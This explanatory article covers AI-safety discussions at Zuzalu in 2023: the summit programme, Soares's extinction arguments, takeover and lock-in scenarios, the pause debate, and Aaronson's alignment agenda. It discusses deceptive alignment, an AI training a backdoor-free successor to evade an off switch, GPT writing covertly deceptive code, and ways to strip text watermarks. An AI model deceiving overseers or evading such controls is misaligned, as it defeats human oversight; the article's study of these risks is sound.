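# AI safety and AI futures discussions at Zuzalu, 2023

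## Zuzalu's AI week: programme, recordings and later accounts

Zuzalu was a temporary community on the Adriatic coast of Montenegro that ran from 25 March to 25 May 2023. About two hundred people lived there for the full two months, in apartments at an off-season resort, and several hundred others came for shorter stays. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, started the project and paid for a substantial part of it. Ethereum is a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and that can also run programs. People from the blockchain field were the largest group of residents. Several days of the programme in early May were about artificial intelligence, mainly the dangers of more advanced systems.

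In *Why I Built Zuzalu*, Buterin (2023) explained that bringing two hundred people together for two months made Zuzalu longer than a conference and larger than a hacker house. Conferences gather thousands of people, he wrote, but a week is too short for deep connections. Hacker houses, where programmers live and work together, can last for years but hold only ten or twenty people. His larger purpose was to find out whether groups formed online could become communities in a physical place, an idea Balaji Srinivasan had popularised in *The Network State* (2022).

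The founding team invited about a dozen people, who invited others. It also circulated an application form among Ethereum developers, especially those working on zero-knowledge proofs (cryptographic proofs that reveal only that a statement is true), people in the longevity and biotech industry, and European rationalists. The rationalist movement began online and is devoted to careful reasoning, and many of its members worry about AI. The team also sought out people interested in governance and community building. It did not seek out AI researchers as such, and they came in through the scheduling system. Any resident could reserve the main meeting room on a web page without asking permission, and the residents' own events grew into tracks.

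"The AI group just kind of emerged by itself," Buterin said on the last day, according to a transcript of *Vitalik Buterin Discusses The 2-Month Zuzalu Experiment* (2023), an episode of the crypto podcast Bankless. He remembered it a little differently in Green Pill's *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026), where he counted people thinking about AI among the communities he had set out to gather. The earlier account is probably more reliable, since it dates from the event and fits the invitation list.

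Zuzalu opened on 25 March 2023, soon after two events that help to explain the interest in AI there. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest language model available to the public, on 14 March. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The Verge's *Will the singularity kill us all?*, a reporter's notes from an AI industry summit at the end of March, covered the fear of extinction and the attendees' opinions of the letter.

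Much of the argument in Montenegro depended on a few terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what people intend or value. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

### The summit, 4 to 6 May

Seed Club Ventures, a venture-capital firm with roots in crypto, organised the AI x Crypto Summit. Sources differ on its dates and length. Zuzalu's event page gives the dates as 4 to 6 May but has a schedule for only two days, Friday 5 May ("Day 0") and Saturday 6 May ("Day 1"). Later in May, Buterin called it a three-day conference. In *AI x Crypto Summit at Zuzalu* (2023), an essay from June, the organisers wrote that they had imagined one day of programming and ended up with a four-day summit.

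The organisers had also pointed visitors to community-run events on 4 and 7 May. The count of four days is right if it includes both, although the essay includes thanks to the hosts of the 7 May workshop for a side event. Most likely, the summit itself lasted two days within a four-day AI week.

The organisers planned an introduction to existential risks for the Friday, along with workshops on language models, values-based alignment and cryptography, and a joint attempt to map the young field of decentralised AI. They scheduled talks and panels for Saturday on alignment and what crypto could contribute to it, followed by lightning talks and a party. The essay describes what took place but gives few dates. Buterin and Emad Mostaque, chief executive of the image-model company Stability AI, sat on a panel with the musician Grimes and the lawyer Puja Ohlhaver. Stuti Pandey of the investment firm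 Kraken Ventures helped organise a technical track on zkML, the use of zero-knowledge proofs to show that a given machine-learning model produced a given output. Mostaque closed the conference with a keynote in favour of open-source AI.

Seed Club Ventures had invested in the keynote speaker's company. This matters because the firm's essay is the only published summary of many of the summit's talks. The essay mentions early investments in Stability AI and in Spawning, whose co-founders also appear on the event page, and presents the firm as a proponent of "pragmatic decentralization". However, it mentions the investments well before its account of the keynote and doesn't connect the two. In his Green Pill interview, Buterin recalled that he had wanted to keep out people who came to Zuzalu looking for things to invest in.

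### The workshop of 7 May

People around Flashbots ran the Sunday programme, from 11:00 to 19:30 at a venue called the Lighthouse. Flashbots is a research organisation that studies maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available to whoever chooses and orders the transactions in a blockchain block. The plan grew out of an evening at a whiteboard in a hacker house at Zuzalu. Flashbots' *From Asimov's Laws to Ethereum's Protocol* (2023), which contains the agenda and abstracts, opens with a passage that Buterin wrote in 2016. He argued that researchers on blockchain incentives and researchers on AI risk face the same problem of regulating a complex, clever and unpredictable system using a simple and inflexible one.

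The morning chapter, "Putting X-Risk in Perspectives", was meant to give everyone concrete scenarios to argue about. The computer scientist Daniel Kang planned to present a timeline of AI capabilities and the dangers of each, and Buterin planned to survey good and bad futures. A speaker called Nikete proposed to compare existential risks with one another, because AI might cause one catastrophe and prevent others. Mike Johnson, a philosopher, planned to ask what a mature science of consciousness would look like. Attendees could give five-minute talks over lunch, with titles such as "How to Overcome the Fear of AGI" and "Levels of Defence in AI Safety".

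The programme after lunch was a survey of alignment. Jessica Taylor was to cover the field's history from 2008 to 2023, and Scott Aaronson was to draw on a year's leave at OpenAI. Nate Soares was scheduled to talk with the software founder Rob Knight for half an hour. Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment longer than almost any other group. Deger Turan of the AI Objectives Institute was to present the Open Agency Architecture, a proposal to let powerful AI act only through outputs checked against a formal model of the world.

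The third chapter, "Moral Characters of Crypto", was about how far the tools of the hosts' own field can make agents cooperate. Phil Daian planned to treat the market for MEV as an unaligned intelligence that already exists. Xinyuan Sun's subject was commitment devices, which bind an agent to an action in advance so that others can rely on it. At the end of the chapter, next to the tea break, the agenda lists "6 Months Moratorium: Game Theory and Decision Theory", with no speaker or abstract. Such a moratorium was the open letter's central demand, but the agenda does not show what anyone said about it.

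"The Art of Abstraction" took up the last ninety minutes and covered looser topics: experiments on fair rules for AI assistants, whether language models can have knowledge, and whether AI can make art.

### Who spoke, and how anyone can tell

The event page lists 46 "participants and speakers", so being listed does not prove that someone gave a talk. In the table below, "abstract, slides, recording" means that the 7 May agenda includes an abstract and links to slides and a recording. An abstract alone shows only what the speaker intended to say. "Organisers' essay" means that Seed Club Ventures described or mentioned the contribution afterwards.

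| Speaker | Affiliation in 2023 | Theme | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | MIRI | Extinction from AGI; alignment | Organisers' essay; abstract; recorded podcast interview |
| Vitalik Buterin | Ethereum | Dystopias and utopias | Abstract, slides, recording |
| Emad Mostaque | Stability AI | Open-source AI | Organisers' essay |
| Jaan Tallinn | Future of Life Institute | Not stated | Organisers' essay (name only) |
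| Scott Aaronson | On leave at OpenAI | "Reform" alignment | Abstract, slides, recording |
| Jessica Taylor | Not stated | History of alignment research | Abstract, slides, recording |
| Deger Turan | AI Objectives Institute | Open Agency Architecture | Abstract, slides, recording; recorded podcast interview |
| Saffron Huang | Collective Intelligence Project | Fair principles for AI | Abstract, slides, recording |
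| Divya Siddarth | Collective Intelligence Project | Collective decisions about AI | Organisers' essay |
| Ellie Hain, Joe Edelman | Rebuilding Meaning | Aligning AI with human values | Organisers' essay |
| Elad Verbin | Lunar Ventures | Unstoppable AI agents on blockchains | Organisers' essay, with one slide |
| Phil Daian | Flashbots | MEV and AI alignment | Abstract, slides, recording |
| Xinyuan Sun | Flashbots | Commitment devices | Abstract, slides, recording |
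| Barry Whitehat | Ethereum Foundation | Stopping AI from bribing people | Abstract, slides, recording |
| Daniel Kang | University of Illinois | Timeline of risks; zkML | Abstracts, slides, recordings |
| Daniel Shorr | Modulus Labs | zkML | Recorded panel; recorded podcast interview |
| Greg Colbourn | CEEALAR, a residence for effective altruists | A global moratorium on AGI, according to his biography | Event page only |

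Most of the summit's recordings went to a Zuzalu page on the site of StreamETH, a group that streams Ethereum events. Seed Club Ventures noted that some talks have no recordings because the speakers asked for that, but it did not say which ones. The four chapters of Flashbots' agenda include fourteen talks with a single named speaker, all with recording links. The agenda has no links for the conversation between Soares and Knight, the joint question session on MEV and the Open Agency Architecture, the lunchtime talks or the moratorium item. Soares may have been one of the speakers who declined, but nobody has said so.

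It is unconfirmed whether the original page still plays the videos. On the grants platform Gitcoin, StreamETH said it had added more than twenty events, including Zuzalu, to a distributed archive intended to last forever. Separately, David Hoffman of Bankless lived at Zuzalu and recorded eighteen podcast interviews there, including the one with Shorr in Bankless' *Zero-Knowledge AI*.

### How participants remembered it

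The organisers were pleased with the event. In their essay, they wrote that it outgrew its plans, that speakers stayed on to share meals and hold side conversations, and that a core theme was that alignment is largely a problem of aligning people. Attendance figures support the claim that the event outgrew its plans. Buterin told Bankless that discussions about AI had drawn over a hundred people, compared with thirty for the lectures on cryptography, even though the community had many cryptographers.

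He was more reserved about what the discussions had achieved. In *Vitalik Buterin Exclusive Interview*, a breakfast conversation that lifespan.io published, he called them fruitful "but also kind of chaotic". Many residents had never encountered serious arguments about AI before Soares presented a radical case that AI would destroy the world, and three days was not enough to close that gap.

Buterin also criticised the theme weeks in general, telling both interviewers that people learn better when a subject returns over months than when it fills one week and vanishes. His examples were synthetic biology and cryptography. The criticism may apply less to AI, which does not seem to have vanished after its week. The lifespan.io interviewer, writing about the last days of Zuzalu, called an AI-driven apocalypse "everyone's favorite topic there".

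Lifespan Research Institute's *Zuzalu*, by a journalist who arrived just before the longevity week, reports that some AI safety people saw no point in funding research on ageing because they expected AI to wipe humanity out soon. Others wanted most resources to go to AI safety first. The longevity camp had its own reason to object, since it was counting on strong AI to solve the biology. When the journalist went to Soares about this, he denied any conflict and said that a sane world would fund both. The article is positive about Zuzalu overall, though the journalist also saw a couple of disputes between well-meaning people nearly get out of hand.

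In July 2023, Bankless' *Revolutionizing AI* introduced two hours of interviews with Soares and Turan. Its summary mentions zkML, trading bots and AI agents on Ethereum, but presents alignment as the focal point of the week and sorts the views on it into "pessimistic and resigned optimistic". Because this is a podcast's framing of two guests, it is weak evidence about a hundred listeners.

AI is almost absent from the retrospectives. Buterin's October 2023 essay covers the breakfast menu, cold plunges, identity software and residents' nationalities, but mentions AI only once, in a remark about San Francisco. Zuzalu's mission statement, which a group of contributors wrote after the event, lists the community's disciplines as longevity, synthetic biology and network states. A year on, Bankless' *The Legacy of Zuzalu* was mainly about successor events. A funding round had supported 32 of them,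 and several had AI on the programme, usually as one subject in a long list.

The outside critics wrote about the politics of projects like Zuzalu and did not discuss the AI sessions. Tiffany (2024), in *Meet Me in the Eternal City*, reported for The Atlantic from the week on new cities and network states, where she heard "propositions with enormous stakes presented one after another in an hour or less". Her complaint about the pace resembles Buterin's about the AI conference. She also saw in these projects a wish to escape democratic government. Lynch, in *Chasing Utopia, Startup Style*, made a similar argument from a distance and treated Zuzalu as a modest relative of the same movement.

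By January 2026, Buterin had concluded that two months had been long enough for people to stop treating Zuzalu as a break from their lives, but that the event had done little to settle what should come next. At the end of 2023, he had chosen to encourage independent successors rather than a single central community. He now put more faith in permanent sites, having noticed while visiting a forty-day successor that all its decorations were made of paper.

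## Extinction risk and the pace of AI development

Nate Soares argued at Zuzalu that AI would probably destroy the world, but the organisers' essay gives his argument only one sentence. He spoke at greater length in an interview with Bankless. The episode's page has no transcript, but the chapter titles for Soares's part, which lasts a little over an hour, run from "Human Coordination" and "Dangers of Superintelligence" through "Chances of Doom" and "Talent is Scarce" to "The Sliver of Utopia". The best guide to his reasoning on these topics is three essays he wrote in July 2022 and October 2023. They don't prove what he said on the podcast, but they are consistent enough with one another that he probably made much the same argument in between.

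### Why Soares expected doom

Soares worries about superintelligence, an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every mental task. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, from October 2023, he starts by describing the systems developers are trying to build, which could bring about a specific and unlikely result over a long period, such as a cancer cure printed on a piece of paper. To succeed, such a system has to keep steering back toward the result when unexpected things happen. Soares describes this as "caring about outcomes", a phrase he uses to describe the system's behaviour without making any claim about how it works inside.

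Soares then argues that the system will care about the wrong outcomes. Engineers grow a modern AI by training it, and he expects it to end up with odd proxies for whatever the training rewarded. Natural selection similarly favoured whatever spread human genes, but people ended up wanting ice cream, and preferring it frozen to melted. He thinks a superintelligence would, by default, pursue nothing that people value.

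Soares doubted that researchers would fix this in time. They have to understand an AI to aim it, and he predicted that they would learn how to make it more powerful before they learned how to aim it. He also doubted that officials could tell a real solution from a fake one. If one laboratory reported that its AI rarely says bad words, and another that its tests showed no ability to deceive people yet, officials would have no mature theory for judging between them. Even a good theory would have to work the first time it mattered. Soares compared this problem to testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob's good behavior while the townspeople can still beat him up is weak evidence of what he will do with an army.

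Nate Soares, posting as So8res, argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that ruin from misaligned AGI was more than 90% likely "in our lifetimes", because so many separate things would have to go right to avoid it. A leading developer would need a workable plan for using AGI to prevent catastrophe, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers would need to solve alignment largely before they had an AGI to study. The organisation that built AGI first would have to recognise a fake alignment solution under pressure and keep its methods from leaking.

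One objection is that a long enough list of hurdles can make anything look hopeless. Suppose humanity has a 30% chance at each of three hurdles (invented figures). Its chance of clearing all three is under 3% if they are independent, but 30% if one underlying factor decides them all. Soares accepted that his hurdles are correlated. He thought humanity's general competence connects them, and he rated that competence very low. His evidence was the American government's response to COVID, which included a ban on private testing. The 90% figure therefore depends heavily on a judgement about institutions, and less on the technical argument than a reader might expect.

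Commenters, including one called titotal, pointed out that So8res also never states the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, replied that evolution barely selected human brains for science, so there is a lot of room for AI to surpass them. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, which overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger granted that this is a "strong hint" rather than a proof. The hint is weaker for laboratory science, where an AI can't run millions of experiments in three days.

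Soares complained in 2022 that most technical work on aligning AGI came from his own small community, and that most of it did not even try to engage with the problems he considered lethal. He thought that survival very likely required either one developer several years ahead of the rest or a group of developers who were all cautious and put little pressure on each other.

He left some hope, since he might be wrong about humanity's competence or about his whole model, or everything might still go right. In MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), he saw "some faint hope" that alignment would prove tractable in the coming decades. He preferred an indefinite pause on progress toward AGI while people tried other routes to a better future, such as copying human brains into computers or enhancing human intelligence.

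Seed Club Ventures wrote that Soares was "certain that AGI doom is coming" and that there was "little we can do to stop it". The first claim modestly exaggerates his "more than 90%". The second is more misleading, because in October he listed steps for governments to take: limit the computing power that laboratories may use, track chips and stop improving them, hire independent actuaries to assess each company's risk, and plan for the moment when a laboratory reports that it can't safely continue. He may have been blunter on stage in May.

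An earlier Bankless interview with Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky may also have influenced how the organisers understood Soares. In the *Full Transcript* of that interview, from February 2023, a host sums up Yudkowsky's message in almost the same words: "there's really not much we can do to stop it". Bankless had also published a milder estimate by the time of the summit. On 3 May, Fortune (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led language model alignment at OpenAI, had told the podcast that the chance of doom might approach 50-50 soon after AI reached human level.

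### Other dangers, and a few utopias

The organisers described Buterin's views as close to Soares's, but with a "slightly more optimistic tone" about the chance of changing course. His plan for the 7 May workshop covered much more than extinction. The abstract in Flashbots' agenda lists his scenarios without explaining them, but most of the names are established terms among rationalists.

"FOOM Doom" is a sudden takeover by an AI that improves itself too quickly for anyone to respond. The "medium-speed descent into madness" is presumably a slower breakdown, in which people lose control of events over months or years. The "locked in" outcomes are "totalitarianism, stagnation, civilizational decline, the human Moloch". A locked-in totalitarian state would use AI to watch and control its people so thoroughly that it could never fall. In stagnation or decline, a civilisation stops improving or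 falls apart, which could happen without a tyrant or rogue machine. "Moloch", a term from an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, means competition that traps everyone in a result nobody wanted.

Among the utopias, "fun theory" is Yudkowsky's name for the study of what would make life worth living once machines could do everything. Coherent extrapolated volition ("CEV") is his proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Buterin grouped it with other ways of combining many people's preferences. "Minimal AI government", which the abstract leaves undefined, probably means an AI that enforces a few basic protections and leaves everything else to people. The last item, human coordination, is the opposite of Moloch.

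The remedies for these dangers conflict. An authority strong enough to stop every AI laboratory on Earth would make a sudden takeover less likely but a totalitarian state more likely. The measures Soares lists for governments require something close to such an authority.

Daniel Kang, who was scheduled to speak just before Buterin, thought that emotion made it hard for people to agree on what the risks were, or on which capabilities would lead to them. His planned timeline was meant to fix that. The approach helps sort the week's arguments, because two people who argue about "AI risk" without saying which capability they mean may not actually disagree. A flood of misinformation requires only fluent text, which GPT-4 could already produce, while Soares's catastrophe requires an AI that can do science and develop technology by itself.

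Nikete's talk, "Eventually We All Die", was to weigh the catastrophes that AI might cause against those it might prevent. The table gives a worked example of this trade-off over one century, using invented inputs throughout.

| | Other dangers small | Other dangers large |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk from other causes, without advanced AI | 6% | 20% |
| The same risk if AI helps to prevent it | 2% | 5% |
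| Extinction risk from AI itself | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of survival without advanced AI | 94% | 80% |
| Chance of survival with it | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| AI risk at which the two choices are equal | 4.1% | 15.8% |

To survive with AI, humanity has to escape both the AI and the remaining dangers, so its chance of survival in the first column is 0.90 × 0.98. With the same 10% risk from AI, building it lowers the overall chance of survival in the first column but raises it in the second. At Soares's 90%, the other dangers would hardly matter, because even an AI that removed all of them would leave only a 10% chance of survival.

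The calculation also leaves out the option of waiting. In the first column, other causes add roughly 0.6% of risk per decade, so a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by about half a percentage point. People who fear AI and think other risks are small should therefore favour a long delay, even if they expect AI to be useful in the end.

Nobody knows the real inputs, so nikete wanted a way to find out whose guesses deserve trust. He proposed that people fine-tune language models to reflect their beliefs, then enter them in a contest that scores how well they predict tomorrow's news from today's. This would at least penalise people who are confidently wrong. But neither the training data nor the next day's news contains an example of human extinction, so a model could predict elections and share prices very well and still be useless at predicting extinction. The abstract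 also mentions near-misses, which might help a little with this problem.

Some people at the summit thought extinction was the wrong thing to concentrate on. Seed Club Ventures, without naming anyone, describes a "clear strand of thinking" that the long-term risk is huge but that more pressing problems would arrive within three to five years, between mid-2026 and mid-2028: a deluge of misinformation, and rogue agents that manipulate people and that nobody can switch off. Elad Verbin's talk probably contributed to the concern about rogue agents. Soares had the opposite priorities. His 90% estimate excludes deliberate misuse, because he thought a civilisation capable of solving alignment could probably deal with misuse too.

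At least one speaker at the summit dismissed the danger. Hareesh, a teacher of Tantric philosophy, argued that AGI would never be conscious and was therefore nothing to worry about. This doesn't rebut Soares's argument, which depends only on an AI steering toward results. Chess programs, for example, can beat any human player, and as far as anyone knows they don't experience anything.

### A pause, or open models

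The moratorium item on the 7 May agenda mentions game theory, which suggests the standard problem with any pause. Every laboratory might prefer that all of them stop, but each does better by continuing while its rivals stop, and each knows the same is true of the others. In notes at the end of the agenda, the hosts ask whether crypto could help people coordinate in the years before AGI, so participants may have discussed that too.

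Greg Colbourn wanted a pause much longer than six months. His biography on Zuzalu's event page calls him an "AI Notkilleveryoneist", a joking label for people whose main concern about AI is that it might kill everyone, and adds "Global moratorium on AGI, now". The page gives no further detail of his view. In his essays, Soares argues more fully for an open-ended halt. He reasons that if alignment research also makes AI more powerful, a short pause to catch up on research could leave the world in more danger than before. He wanted the slogan to be "stop entirely" rather than a request for more time.

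Jaan Tallinn supported the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter proposing the six-month pause. The event page describes him as an AI investor, a founding engineer of Skype and a co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The organisers recorded only that he spoke at the summit, not whether he defended the letter.

The closing keynote was about who should control AI rather than how fast it should advance. By the organisers' account, Emad Mostaque observed that laboratories such as OpenAI admit their systems could be dangerous, then asked whether people were comfortable that the leading team was closed and had "zero transparency or oversight". The question is a good one, but open-source AI is only one possible answer. Outside inspectors could also examine a closed laboratory without anyone publishing its models. Mostaque's company published its models,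 so he had a commercial reason to prefer open source, as did the organisers, who had invested in the company.

Soares replied directly to the case for openness that October, though without naming Mostaque. In MIRI's post he wrote that at some point, perhaps in decades and perhaps within a year, AI would be so capable that releasing a model's weights would all but guarantee extinction. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. He thought publication already did more harm than good in 2023, because it increased the number of developers who would have to agree to slow down and left a public trail that others could follow to a dangerous discovery. Like Mostaque, Soares refused to take the companies' word on safety, which was the reason for his independent actuaries.

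This debate is unresolved. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a choice between restricting access to powerful models to prevent some disasters and distributing them widely to avoid concentrating power. Its author expects neither extreme to turn out well.

### What the speakers did next

Buterin sought a position between the two. In November 2023 he published *My techno-optimism*, which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The essay introduced d/acc, a programme for speeding up technologies that defend people and spread power, rather than those that help attackers or concentrate control. A summary of Wiblin and Harris's *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (2024) lists four kinds of defence, including sturdier physical infrastructure and protection against disease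 through better vaccines. According to the same summary, Buterin rejected slowing or pausing AI.

Rob Wiblin, introducing the interview for 80,000 Hours, said that the essay had won praise from two opposing camps, one of which wanted to speed AI up. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) wrote in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that the essay combined ideas that people often think are in tension, and that neither "stop" nor "go faster" described it.

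Any influence Zuzalu had on d/acc can only be inferred. The talk of 7 May named both takeover and totalitarianism as dangers, and d/acc is a plan for avoiding the first without causing the second, so Buterin was clearly working on the problem in Montenegro. But his later writing about Zuzalu focused on other things. His October essay barely mentions AI, and in *The end of my childhood* (2024) he remembered Zuzalu for the people ten years younger than him who were running projects there.

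By January 2025 Buterin sounded more worried. Bitcoinist quoted a new essay in which he said that superintelligence might be only five years away and that "it's not clear that the default outcome is automatically positive". This warning about timing and direction can't be converted into a percentage to compare with Soares's. Buterin had also changed his proposed remedy somewhat, writing that "we can't just accelerate the good" and that he wanted legal liability and regulation alongside defensive technology.

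In April 2026 he debated Guillaume Verdon, chief executive of the chip company Extropic and a leading advocate of accelerating AI. Andreessen's firm, a16z, hosted the debate. Its *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026) lists the subjects as whether anyone can or should steer AI progress, the risks of concentrated power, and how open source affects who benefits. The summit's last day covered similar subjects.

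According to the encyclopedia article *Nate Soares*, MIRI shifted in 2023 from alignment research to warning policymakers and the public, and Soares went from executive director to president. In September 2025 he and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title makes extinction conditional on someone building superintelligence. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), he called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence, partly because nobody would get a second try. He made the same case on a podcast from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, where the host asked whether the United States and China could realistically agree to a worldwide freeze.

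A more recent and milder open letter asked the American government to support work with other countries on technical and political methods to "deliberately pace" AI development as it becomes automated (Willison, 2026).

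## Proposals for aligning AI

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, thought alignment research was worth doing even if people like Soares were right about doom. He had spent most of his career on quantum computing before his year at OpenAI. In his slides for 7 May, *Reform AI Alignment* (2023), he argued that scientists generally need either data or a clear mathematical theory as an external check on whether they are wrong. Alignment had lacked both until very recently, but language models were now starting to supply the data. He advised researchers to start where progress was possible, whatever worried them most about AI.

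The title slide lists Montenegro as the location, but neither the slides nor the programme shows whether Aaronson attended in person or spoke by video. He did most of his work for OpenAI remotely from Austin, so either is plausible.

Scott Aaronson explained the word "Reform", a joke about the branches of Judaism, in a November 2022 blog post also titled *Reform AI Alignment*. He calls Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI the "Orthodox" branch. Reformers study existing AI systems, worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI as about AI deceiving its makers, and expect a slow disaster that experts foresee but fail to prevent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI-risk researcher, commented that four of the post's eight contrasts mischaracterised the Orthodox side.

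Aaronson listed seven areas where he thought near-term progress was possible:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers
- tests for dangerous capabilities, to serve as "fire alarms"
- interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network
- "neurocryptography", the study of secret behaviours that someone could plant in a model
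- watermarking of text that a model writes
- learning in dangerous environments, where a wrong guess can be fatal, as in the game Minesweeper
- a theory of how models behave in situations unlike their training

Neurocryptography grew out of a 2022 proof by Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues. They showed how a trainer can plant a backdoor in some shallow networks that is practically impossible to find, even for someone who can read all the network's weights. In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, from November 2022, Aaronson proposed using such a backdoor as an off switch that an AI couldn't find and remove. The AI might get around it by training a successor without the backdoor, but it would then have to make sure the successor shared its goals.

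### Watermarking

Watermarking was Aaronson's most advanced project. A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. It gives each candidate for the next token a probability, and the server picks one at random according to those probabilities. Aaronson's scheme changes only the source of the randomness. It uses a secret key to turn each candidate, together with the four tokens before it, into a number r between 0 and 1 that looks random to anyone without the key. As Aaronson explained to Daniel Filan in an April 2023 podcast interview, the server then picks the candidate with the largest r^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that candidate.

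Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 0.8 and "large" a probability of 0.2, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.9. "Big" scores 0.5^1.25, or about 0.42. "Large" scores 0.9^5, or about 0.59, so the server writes "large". With an r of 0.8, "large" would have scored only 0.33 and lost. With these probabilities, "large" wins whenever its r is greater than the fourth root of the r for "big". If both r values are random, this happens exactly 20% of the time, so each word appears as often as the model's probabilities specify and the quality of the writing doesn't suffer.

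The detector needs the key and the text, but not the prompt. It recalculates r for every token and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which is large when r is close to 1. Ordinary text averages 1 per token, while choices like the one above average about 1.38. After a hundred such choices, the total would be around 138 instead of 100, a gap of nearly four standard deviations.

Real text offers fewer free choices. After "The ball rolls down the", the model gives "hill" a probability above 99%, so the watermark can barely affect which word comes next. Aaronson proved that the length of text the detector needs grows with the inverse square of the model's average uncertainty per token, so halving the uncertainty quadruples the length needed. In his 2022 lecture he said that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice.

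The signal survives small edits, which leave most runs of five tokens intact, but larger changes destroy it. On his slides, Aaronson imagined a student asking for an essay on feminism in Shakespeare with "pineapple" between every two words. Once the student deletes the pineapples, none of the original five-token runs remain. The student could also ask for the essay in Spanish or Pig Latin and translate it. His possible countermeasures included refusing such requests and calculating r from single words. He told Filan that he didn't know how to defend against translation, or against a weaker model paraphrasing the text.

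OpenAI never used the scheme for text. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson wrote that OpenAI's leaders worried mostly about losing customers to a competitor that didn't watermark. Google built something similar into its Gemini models but restricted who could run the detector. In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced a version for Claude, traced the approach to Aaronson's proposal and gave compliance with the EU's AI Act as the reason.

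Text watermarking still has its old limits. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that Claude's watermark may appear in text that a person only asked Claude to translate or proofread, and may disappear from text that is short or heavily rewritten. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a detector open to selected users, with wider access planned. Aaronson sees promise in marking concepts rather than words, though he cites a theoretical result suggesting that no method will be foolproof.

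Watermarking makes it harder for people to hide their use of a model. It does not change the model's goals, so it counts as alignment only in Aaronson's broad sense.

### Emeralds and deception

The problem of unfamiliar situations is closer to what Soares feared. Aaronson illustrated it with a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue from then on. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", but the two descriptions predict different colours from 2030.

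Whether "grue" or "green" needs a date in its definition depends on which words you start with, so the date doesn't show that grue is more complicated. Goodman's puzzle also has the word "bleen", for things that are blue until 2030 and green afterwards. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue until 2030 and bleen afterwards.

Aaronson used the grue puzzle as a much simpler analogue of deceptive alignment, in which an AI behaves well during training because it is waiting for a better opportunity. Until then, its record looks just like an honest AI's. He wrote that the learning theory of the 1980s could not handle even grue.

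He thought the key was sparsity, meaning a preference for rules that depend on few things. In deep learning, he noted, this preference comes from the network's design and from weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the network's connections. The slides don't spell out the argument, but it presumably runs as follows. A network that receives colour and date as separate inputs needs only the colour to learn "green", but needs both to learn "grue". The date never improves a prediction during training, so the penalty shrinks its connection towards zero. Goodman's trick with vocabulary fails because a camera can measure colour but not grueness.

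Sparsity should help against distinctions that are useless during training. Deception is harder to address, because an AI that can tell when people are checking its work may score better by using that information. Aaronson said only that he thought sparsity was the answer. USC's abstract for a later talk, *Theoretical Computer Science and AI Alignment*, still lists guarantees about unfamiliar situations among the areas where theory might contribute.

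### Learning from weak systems

Much of Aaronson's agenda assumes that lessons from systems like GPT-4 will carry over to far more capable ones. Kokotajlo doubted this in his comment on the 2022 post. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, could show which methods would work on an AGI that might be deceiving its makers. Filan raised a similar objection in his interview with Aaronson.

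Aaronson agreed that humanity sounded doomed if AI jumped straight from harmless to secretly plotting, but he found it more plausible that AI would learn to deceive as it learns everything else, by doing it badly at first. His example was GPT's response to a request for a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently. The code contained a condition named "not five" that applied when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's attempt at deception, and expected researchers to see deception at an elementary school student's level before they faced anything worse.

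The reply is good advice about where to spend effort, since work can only help if there is time for it, but it is weaker as evidence that we have that time. Aaronson said he would move toward the pessimists if some measure of ability were trending toward a level that researchers had already agreed was dangerous, and that he would then want to "slam the brakes". But he had no such measure, and he asked "what is even the y-axis?" on a slide about dangerous-capability tests.

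### Alignment as a layer

Jessica Taylor's survey of alignment research from 2008 to 2023 opened the afternoon. According to the abstract in Flashbots' agenda, Taylor planned to explain how researchers had formulated, reframed and solved the field's problems, then turn to the fundamental obstacles and current lines of work. Aaronson's 2022 lecture gives a rough idea of the field near the end of that period. He described eight approaches: off switches, simulated test worlds, interpretability, AIs that debate one another, trusted AIs that check their successors, mathematical proofs about programs, a precise definition of human values, and machines that learn values from human writing.

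Soares and Rob Knight planned to separate alignment from other concerns, such as ethics, by comparing it to a layer of internet software. Engineers divide the internet's work into layers so that they can repair one without redesigning the rest. For example, the layer that carries data between machines works the same way whatever the data contains. By analogy, alignment would involve making an AI reliably pursue a target, while ethics would involve choosing the target.

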